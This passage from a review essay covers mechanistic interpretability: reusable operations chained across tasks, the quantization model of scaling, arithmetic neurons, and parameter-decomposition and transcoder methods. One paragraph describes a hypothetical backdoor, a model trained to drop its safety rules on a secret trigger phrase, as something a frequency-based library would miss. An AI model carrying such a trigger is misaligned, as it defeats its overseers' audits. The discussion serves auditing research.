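|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT rule gives the right behaviour | 100% | 84.6% | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| LOAD rule gives the right behaviour | 100% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| LOAD works from SELECT's predicted state | 99.0% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 59.8% |
| Baseline for the combined test | 94.5% | 67.5% | 17.5% | 0% |

The baseline matters for interpreting the combined test. For numbers in Qwen, the baseline was already within 5.5 percentage points of the maximum score, and the rules raised it by 4.5 points. The improvement was much larger in Gemma and Llama, even though Llama's final score was the lowest.

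SELECT and LOAD occurred in different layers in the three models, so a list organised by location would have separate entries for each model. Part of LOAD also carried over to new kinds of detail. A rule the researchers fitted to birth cities, former jobs, ages and weekly hours retrieved current cities 75% of the time, current jobs 60% and commuting times 93%. No control exceeded 20%.

### Linking three operations

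A reusable operation should also work with operations from other tasks. Chen and colleagues found LOAD in a task about looking up records, ADD in arithmetic and COMPARE in a task about quantities. When they copied activations directly from one operation into the next, none of the links between operations worked, because the operations represent numbers differently.

They therefore fitted two translators for each link, one to read the first operation's result and one to write it in a form the next operation could use. They call this a "neural calling convention", after the rules for passing values between parts of a computer program. They fitted each translator using only its own operation's original task, never a pair of operations. With the translators, the three possible links worked 84% to 95% of the time.

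The main test used all three operations on a new problem. A weather station might report 47, have a correction of 6 and trigger an alert at 50. LOAD retrieves the reading, ADD applies the correction and COMPARE decides whether 53 is above, below or equal to the threshold. The results for 150 such questions were:

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Three linked operations | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Reference: COMPARE receives the model's own correct state | 90.0% | 80.0% |
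| Model answers immediately | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| Model writes out its reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Best control | 31.3% | 30.7% |

Qwen's chain scored 81%, fairly close to the 90% reference score for giving the last operation the right input. It was right on all 100 questions where the two numbers differed, but on only 42% of those where they were equal. Gemma's chain did worse when the numbers differed, with 72% right, compared with 100% when they were equal.

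When the researchers made LOAD read a different station, the answer changed to match that station's reading in 99% of cases in Qwen and 92% in Gemma, so the chain wasn't merely pushing the models towards likely answers. Chains with more additions also worked, though errors built up. On questions with unequal numbers, accuracy fell from 99% with two operations to 85% with ten.

### Running an operation and using it

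These experiments show that researchers can run the operations, but a model might not use them that way on its own. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two artificial transformers that behaved identically. One relied on a particular internal state, and the other on a duplicate of it. Changing the original state changed the later computation in all 64 cases in the first transformer and in none in the second. A researcher who could read the state equally well in both might wrongly conclude that both used it.

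They therefore looked for signs that Qwen and Gemma use the same parts of their activations during normal operation. They took two prompts that differed in one place and had different answers, then copied only the part of the activations that an operation reads from one prompt to the other. This changed the answer 89% to 99% of the time for LOAD, ADD and COMPARE. Copying everything except that part changed it at most 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the models rely on those parts to perform the individual operations.

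There is no such evidence for the chain. When Qwen had to answer the weather-station questions immediately, it was right only a third of the time, so it evidently wasn't running the whole program successfully in one pass. The researchers' software had to start each operation and carry the result to the next. In a later test, Qwen chose the operations and their order correctly on all 400 questions, but the software still ran them one at a time. On a different problem, adding up the energy costs of a two-part route, answering immediately was more accurate (92.5%) than using the linked operations (71.3%), so the model may have a better method than the one the researchers assembled.

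The researchers' choices also strongly influenced which operations they could find. Their tables always had records and fields, so a division into choosing a record and reading a field was likely to fit. In one test, the method recovered this structure from eight unlabelled states, but the researchers had set it to look for a two-by-four arrangement. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this dependence on labels. It compares internal states by how a model responds to operations chosen only after those states have formed. In a test with 16 artificial models, its method identified the right kind of internal organisation in 14. The paper limits its claims to the operations and kinds of organisation it tested.

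Judging sameness by function also makes a library's entries harder to count. Chen and colleagues note that an operation need not be primitive and may break down in more than one way. LOAD could be one entry or separate entries for finding a row, finding a column and copying what is there. Researchers could therefore agree that two models use LOAD and still disagree about how many primitives either one has.

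## How much of a model would a small library leave unexplained?

LOAD, ADD and COMPARE are enough to answer a question about a weather station, but a language model also has to continue recipes, court judgments and football reports, each of which may need skills that the others don't. If most of a model's work depends on a huge number of skills, each of which it seldom uses, a short list of operations will explain only the common cases. This is the most serious objection to the primitives view. A theory of why larger models perform better lets us roughly estimate how much such a list would miss.

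### Learning skills in order of use

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some of its abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both facts. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. A quantum might retrieve a fact, run an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, so training should produce the most useful ones first. Finally, they assume that usefulness follows a power law. If we rank the quanta by how often the model needs them, the $k$-th one helps with a random prediction with probability

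$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

Here $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ is the sum of $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ over every $k$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly use falls as $k$ grows. With $\alpha = 1$, the model uses the thousandth quantum a millionth as often as the first, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, about one two-thousandth as often.

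Suppose that each prediction depends on only one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss there from $b$ to $a$. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The sum shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, so the loss falls toward its floor $a$ as a power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same curve as the model gets larger. The sudden gain from each quantum is too small to see in the average.

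Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in data they designed for the purpose. The data contained 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task asked whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell smoothly.

### How much do the first thousand skills cover?

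The sum in the loss formula is also the share of use that falls outside the first $n$ skills:

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\zeta(1.1)$ is about 10.6, so the denominator is about 1.06. Since $1000^{-0.1}$ is about 0.50, a library of a thousand skills leaves 47% of use uncovered. A million skills leave 24%. Halving the uncovered share takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many skills, and covering 90% of use would take nearly six billion. But for $\alpha = 1$, a thousand skills leave only 0.06% uncovered.

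The objection therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$, which Michaud and colleagues estimated in two ways. First, they measured how the loss of the Pythia models fell with size and got an exponent of 0.083, after leaving out the largest model because it didn't fit the trend. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.076 for other language models in 2020. But 0.083 describes the total loss, and in the theory only the loss above the floor follows a power law. If half the loss came from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove, $\alpha$ would be closer to 0.17, and a thousand skills would leave 28% uncovered instead of 54%.

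Their second method was to look for the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated for each one how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar effects, on the theory that the model uses the same machinery to predict them. In one group, each token continued a numbered sequence. Most groups involved predicting the same token each time, though usually for a consistent reason.

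The decline in group sizes implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the researchers' artificial data, where $\alpha$ was 0.4, the same method gave about 0.1. The researchers had also removed tokens that the model could predict by induction, partly because these were so common. The groups therefore leave out induction, the best candidate for a primitive.

| $\alpha$ | Basis | Left out by 1,000 skills | Left out by 1,000,000 skills |
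|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Low end of the group estimate | 74% | 56% |
| 0.083 | Loss of the Pythia models | 54% | 30% |
| 0.24 | Sizes of the groups | 17% | 3% |
| 0.44 | High end of the group estimate | 4% | 0.2% |

With estimates this uncertain, a thousand skills might cover nearly everything or only a quarter of what a model does.

A long tail is at least as big a problem for the enumeration view. Michaud and colleagues write that if their hypothesis is right, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". But with $\alpha = 0.1$, a list of 34 million skills, as long as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, would still leave out 17% of skill use. In 2025, Michaud and colleagues applied this reasoning to how sparse autoencoders divide their latents among features.

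### Does later work support the model?

Michaud and colleagues say the riskiest assumption in their theory is that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved gradually with size or at several different sizes. This fits the theory if several quanta help with the same token, but the researchers concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why language models with a more expressive design improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why repeating the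 same text has limited benefits, since repetition adds no new rare skills. The last two papers assume discrete skills, so their success is only indirect evidence that such skills exist.

There is better evidence that models learn skills in a regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters during training and recorded when each first reached a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. The agreement dropped substantially when they instead measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

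A stable order doesn't show that frequency determines the order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other explanations, including that some skills are prerequisites for others. If so, the coverage calculation mistakenly treats skills as separate items on a list.

### Rare behaviours from common operations

Defenders of the primitives view can reply that the tail consists of combinations of primitives. Twenty primitives in chains of three make $20^3$, or 8,000, different programs, and chains of four make 160,000. If three operations each have a one in a hundred chance of being the next step, whatever came before, then a program that runs all three in a given order has a one in a million chance, although none of its parts is rare. The power law could therefore apply to the programs that models run without applying to the operations that make up those programs.

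This also fits the hypothesis that generalisation comes from shared computation, which the field relies on, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). A model that stored all 8,000 programs separately would have no obvious way to run one it had never seen in training.

The figure of 8,000 is a maximum, because many chains make no sense and some operations can't use each other's results. Chen and colleagues had to fit translators before LOAD, ADD and COMPARE would work together. Some mechanism in the model must also select the right chain, and a full account of when it selects each one could be long even if the library is short.

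Liu and colleagues tested composition by building 38 of their tasks from simpler ones. For example, turning "write" into "WRITING" combines forming the "-ing" version of a verb with putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three cases before both. A model can't be building a skill from a part it doesn't have. However, the last three cases all involved a task about a word's first letter, so a model might have had the ability but struggled with that prompt.

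They also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training, using other tasks that the model represents in a similar way. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when those tasks included other combined tasks, and by about 24 when they were all simple. Part of the difference may come from having fewer tasks to predict from. But combined tasks may also share something that their parts lack, possibly the ability to chain operations, which a library that lists only the parts would leave out.

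All these tasks are artificial, so they show little about how much of ordinary text a simple operation explains. Sun and Toneva made a first attempt to measure this in GPT-2, using their test of whether two procedures are equivalent. They compared predicting the next token in ordinary sentences with naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens, significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and no higher than average for articles and prepositions. This suggests that one grammatical procedure may help with several kinds of prediction, but it doesn't measure how much text that procedure explains.

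### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that addition in four language models is messier than the ideal library primitive we might expect it to be. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer there.

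Only about 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, mattered much. Many responded to a simple pattern and raised the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron fired on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180. Others responded to the size of one of the numbers, to a pattern of digits or to the remainder after division by some number. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

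No single rule solves a problem, but several together can. A rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, for results with a remainder of 2 after division by 3, would leave only 158. The neurons raise the scores of some answers rather than eliminating others, so the right answer can still score highest if a few neurons misfire.

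The researchers took the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four basic operations and matched 91% of them to patterns defined in advance. They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On problems that fit the pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. In a Pythia model, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem reduced accuracy almost to zero, even at the earliest stage of training they tested.

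The whole circuit scored 0.96 out of 1 when the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average value. This measure compares the score of the right answer with the highest score, rather than counting solved problems, so a circuit can do well while slightly preferring a wrong answer. The figure of 91% is also generous, because a neuron only had to overlap with a pattern by 60% to count. The account is not very good at predicting mistakes. On problems that Llama got wrong, more neurons matched on average than on problems it got right, although they gave the right answer slightly less support.

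If this is how models add, a library's ADD entry describes the result of thousands of narrow rules. The rules belong to a few families, so "range" plus two limits is enough to describe many of them. But someone would still have to find the limits for each neuron, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three.

### One adding mechanism or thousands of rules?

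Later studies have found more order in the arithmetic neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, identified the same kinds of neurons in three Llama models and found that symbols, word problems and Python code share many of them. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run fixed over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons' activations fixed almost none. This is good evidence that the formats share neurons, but weaker evidence that these neurons do the arithmetic, because neurons so late in the network may simply be carrying the answer.

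*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three models use a single method. They represent numbers as points on a helix and combine them with a version of the Clock, the method some small networks use for modular addition.

The strongest evidence for a reusable adding mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that help the model add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To work out which month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the internal result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

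Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum's position in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, for instance, the group for cycles of 5 indicates a remainder of 2, and the group for cycles of 2 indicates an even number.

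By Nikankin and colleagues' criteria, many such neurons would probably count as separate rules about remainders. So the two accounts may partly describe the same kind of machinery, one as a bag of rules and the other as a single mechanism with several parts. The second account is more informative because it implies, as the first doesn't, that the model may add correctly and then fail to convert the sum to a month. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal results from month questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved them into ordinary addition problems, the model produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

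They examined only one model, though, and didn't explain how it converts 14 to February. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that cycles of this kind matter much less in Gemma 4 12B. The directions that best fit these cycles gave only 23% as much control over the answer as a larger set of directions did, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Juan and colleagues found a different kind of sharing in Gemma. The model represented a problem's answer along different directions depending on whether the problem was in text or an image. Controlling answers in one format with directions from the other was only about 53% as effective as using the format's own directions. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit raised this to 91%. These results show that the model represents the answer similarly in both formats, but the researchers took their measurements five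 layers before the end of the network, so they don't show that the formats share the step that computes it.

No account of arithmetic yet covers all these models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for different digit positions and calls a unified understanding an open problem. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) says that one model may contain both heuristics and exact computation. "The model adds" can therefore be a good summary of a step in a longer procedure, but it doesn't explain how the model adds or predict when it will get the sum wrong.

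### Facts and operations

Part of the tail may be stored facts rather than operations. Michaud and colleagues count retrieving a fact as a quantum, so a model that knows the capitals of 195 countries could have 195 quanta for them. On the primitives view, it could have one operation for looking up capitals and 195 stored facts.

A network can sometimes replace stored answers with an operation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a model that first memorised examples of a calculation and later replaced them with a compact circuit, which was possible because a rule connects the examples. But the capital of Burkina Faso can't be worked out from a rule, so the model has to store the fact that it is Ouagadougou. A better library of operations won't shorten the list of such facts.

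One common account of how models store facts treats an MLP as a memory. Leaving out offsets, its output is

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Each neuron compares the input $\mathbf{x}$ with a "key" $\mathbf{k}_i$. The function $\sigma$ turns the match into an activation, which determines how much of the "value" $\mathbf{v}_i$ the neuron adds to the output. In the simplest case, a key would match a request for the capital of Burkina Faso, and the value would raise the score of "Ouagadougou". A library could describe this process once without listing the keys and values.

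But the formula applies to every neuron in an MLP of this kind. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both use it for arithmetic neurons, whose keys match patterns in numbers. "The MLP looks something up" is therefore too vague to be a useful entry, like the broadest version of the induction rule. An entry has to explain how the model builds the input to a particular kind of lookup and how it uses the output.

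Whether the missing facts matter depends on the question. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks is to translate a Spanish word into English and reverse its letters, so that "hola" becomes "olleh". A library can explain the two steps and their order. To predict the output, we also need to know that the model translates "hola" as "hello". Without a list of the capitals a model has learned, we can explain how it answers questions about them, but we can't predict whether it will wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

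For that question, we can ask the model. The omission is more serious when nobody knows which fact to ask about. Suppose someone has trained a model to ignore its safety rules whenever a secret phrase appears. Recognising a phrase and switching to different instructions may be operations the model uses all the time, in which case only the stored phrase makes them dangerous. Coverage wouldn't reveal the phrase either, because it depends on how often the model uses something. A phrase that never occurs in ordinary text adds nothing to the uncovered share, so a library could explain 100% of normal use and still miss it.

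## Can a full decomposition and a small library be combined?

Both views promise a description of the model, and descriptions can be compared by length. A description that uses a library has three costs: writing out the library, saying where the model uses each entry, and writing out whatever fits no entry. Measured in bits, the total is

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_j \ell(T_j)}_{\text{library}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{fits}} u_i}_{\text{uses}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{does not fit}} \ell(C_i)}_{\text{exceptions}}$$

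where $\ell$ is the length of a template $T_j$ or a circuit $C_i$, and $u_i$ is the number of bits needed to specify one use of a template. A plain catalogue has no library and treats every circuit as an exception.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 1,000 circuits and each takes 500 bits to describe, so a full catalogue takes 500,000 bits. If every circuit is a variation on one of 20 templates, the templates take 10,000 bits at 500 each, and describing the circuits as variations takes 60,000 at 60 each, for a total of 70,000. If 300 circuits fit no template, the templates still take 10,000 bits, the other 700 circuits take 42,000, and the 300 exceptions take 150,000. The total is then 202,000 bits, and the exceptions account for about three quarters of it.

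On the primitives view, a researcher could stop after the first 52,000 bits, which explain 700 of the thousand circuits. On the enumeration view, the researcher needs all 202,000 bits, but the library still helps, because the plain catalogue is two and a half times as long. This library would shorten the description even if only 23 circuits fitted it, so a shorter description is weak evidence that a library explains most of the model.

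The number of templates can be misleading too. Choosing one of 20 takes only about 4.3 bits, so most of the 60 bits specify where the circuit is and what it works on. A vaguer template leaves more to specify at each use. If each use took 400 bits, the description would grow from 70,000 bits to 410,000, even though there would still be only 20 templates.

Nobody has a full list of a language model's circuits, so nobody can measure the length of its description in this way. But some researchers have built the idea of a short description into their methods.

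### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights that carry out a network's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up the activations that result from it. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for components that add up to it. They want the network to need as few components as possible on any given input, and each component to be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions. In their example, a network might spread the fact that the sky is blue over many neurons in several layers, but a single direction in the space of its weights could still hold it. Removing that direction from the weights should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then.

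The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the network's output on a given input, keeps the $k$ most influential components and trains them to reproduce that output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right $k$ in advance.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. They split each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, called subcomponents:

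$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{T}$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ is in its input and adds a proportional amount of $\mathbf{u}_c$ to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Instead of fixing $k$, the method trains an extra function to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). It then multiplies each subcomponent by

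$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $g_c$ is the predicted importance and $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays at full strength, while a removable one can have any strength. The network has to give its original output anyway, and a penalty pushes the importance values towards zero.

The method gives removable parts random strengths because switching them all off can make one mechanism look like several. Suppose a network has one weight that doubles its input, and a decomposition splits it into parts of 2, 2 and −2, which add up correctly. The decomposition marks only the first part as essential for pictures of cats and only the second for pictures of dogs. With the other parts off, the output is right both times, so the network appears to have two specialised mechanisms. But if the second part stays on for a cat while the third is off, the output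 is four times the input. Varying the strengths reveals this error. The loss of a sparse autoencoder doesn't include such a test.

Randomly chosen strengths are seldom the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging strengths. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first version to cover a whole language model.

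### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed everything except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, but it used only about 10,000 in total and about 205 of those on a typical token.

Some of VPD's subcomponents are more natural units than attention heads. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens, so a catalogue of heads would list the same behaviour several times. Using VPD, the researchers traced much of this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents spread across the heads, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Of the query subcomponents they tested, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

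Unlike sparse autoencoders, VPD didn't produce more pieces when it was allowed more. As the researchers raised the limit from half to four times its original value, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count. This looks like the correct length for the list. But the pieces themselves were less stable than their number. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions, in which case an auditor's complete list would be only one of many possible lists.

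The list also leaves out some of what the model does. Using only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 12% of its training. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary could make the predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Some combinations of supposedly removable pieces therefore have a large effect on the predictions.

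Part of this weakness may be unavoidable. Suppose 100 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some activation because of superposition. If the signs are random, the total usually has a magnitude of about 0.1. An adversary can raise the total to about 0.5 by removing only the idle circuits that add −0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to an adversary they should require.

The choice of test greatly affects the length of an explanation, so an explanation may be short because its test was easy. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.55. When the researchers deleted everything outside the circuit, 14 subcomponents were enough to reproduce this prediction, but that circuit failed completely against the adversary. A circuit that had to withstand the adversary on a similar prediction, after "< u", needed 162 subcomponents.

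### Decomposing less of a model, or a larger one

Full decomposition takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all component per matrix. The method also trains on ordinary text with the catch-all switched on, because otherwise the other components could have unpredictable effects outside the chosen inputs.

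Using the same four-layer model, they chose CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made from only these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, but it failed on English and on every other programming language tested.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a 12-layer model with about 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its other predictions barely changed. The training never rewarded the ability to rewire the model this way, so the result is good evidence that the subcomponents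 correspond to something real. However, the result covers only two short memorised phrases, which are probably among the easiest things to edit.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) covers the largest models so far. Its method, ASPD, ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output directly. The paper decomposes all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components. It also decomposes one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B.

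A language model was used to test whether the components had clear meanings. It was shown four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and was asked to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, which may explain part of the gap. In ASPD, Cao and colleagues dropped two requirements that had helped make parameter decomposition attractive, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. The components no longer have to add up to the original weights, and unused components no longer have to be removable in any combination. Without the second requirement, training doesn't penalise a false split like the one into cats and dogs.

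ASPD recovered parts of the circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose between two names, including components for repeated names and for induction. Removing one pair of components from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Other components were too broad. One represented "the token after a name", although the circuit depends on which name that is.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

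Another way to study computation is to replace parts of the model with something easier to understand. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few latents from a large set. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the description of a feature that would otherwise be repeated across layers.

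An attribution graph shows how the active latents influence one another and the final prediction on one prompt. Researchers calculate the strength of each link, then discard the weak ones. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Researchers also treat each head's attention pattern as given, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph showed latents for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

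They also found a latent that the model reuses. It helps add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it was active both in ordinary sums and when the model worked out the year of a journal volume from its number. In this case, a catalogue built for coverage included an operation that serves several purposes.

The researchers judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Because they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary behaviour they could explain. Still, these results fall well short of a complete account.

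A transcoder can also produce the right output in the wrong way. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in their small model with transcoders trained to preserve its final predictions. Some of these raised the loss by only 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, but by around 3 when each received the slightly inaccurate output of the earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on the inaccurate inputs did badly on the original activations, so they had evidently learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. VPD was much steadier, raising the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whichever way the researchers tested it, though the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for.

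Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that attribution graphs, including their own, record how strongly one part influenced another but not the function connecting them. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, so even a perfect graph for every prompt wouldn't fully describe the model.

### Training models to have short descriptions

If existing models are too tangled to describe briefly, developers could train simpler ones. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), the source of Gao's comparison of circuit sizes, Gao, Rajaram and other OpenAI researchers trained transformers with almost all weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For a given task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do it when all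 the others were fixed at their average values.

In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can check every step it uses to do this. One neuron detects that a mark is present, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

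Across the tasks tested, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. In the invented example, shrinking each circuit's description by that factor would cut the plain catalogue from 500,000 bits to about 31,000, or about 31 bits per circuit. Specifying one use of a template takes 60 bits, so a library may not be worth having if circuits are simple enough.

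But the sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. They tried to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, but the results were preliminary. The tasks were simple and chosen by hand, so small circuits for them don't show that the whole model has a short description.

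### Is a decomposition a library?

None of these methods looks for templates. In parameter decomposition, reuse means the model uses the same piece of its weights for many inputs. If two layers perform the same operation with different weights, the decomposition lists the operation twice.

A small example shows how much sharing the targeted method can find. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model on the numpy and pandas prompts together, they got 77 subcomponents. They compared these with decompositions of each prompt alone and matched 32 to both prompts, 18 only to numpy and 19 only to pandas. Listing the matched subcomponents separately for each prompt would take 101 entries, whereas a shared list takes 69, a modest reduction for two prompts that differ by a single word.

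The CSS results suggest that the model sometimes has separate parts for similar jobs. One subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. This doesn't show whether the model indents Python by the same operation elsewhere in its weights. Finding out would require comparing what the subcomponents do. Chen and colleagues' test for LOAD and ADD, which ignores location, could in principle be applied to the output of a decomposition.

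VPD does have an explicit description-length calculation, which it uses to group subcomponents into larger components. If there are $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is in use and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The term $\log_2 k$ is the cost of saying which group is in use, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of spelling out each subcomponent. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, $\alpha$ is 10, and two single subcomponents are each in use on 100 tokens. Kept apart, they cost about 4,660 bits. If they coincide on 90 tokens, merging them lowers this to about 3,660. If they coincide on only 20, merging raises it to about 5,990.

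This formula leaves out the bits needed to write down the library, because the library is written down only once and those bits become negligible over a large enough dataset. Going from 20 groups to a million adds only about 16 bits to each use. The formula therefore favours a short description of each input over a small library, and a component that the model hardly ever uses has almost no effect on the total. The grouping also depends only on which subcomponents are used on the same token, so it could separate the query and key parts of an induction head, which belong together.

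A deeper difficulty is deciding what the bits should measure. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including what happens when subcomponents interact inside a neuron, but they minimise the description length of the weights in use. They regard this as a stand-in and say that the field has no principled measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### Judging methods by what they are good for

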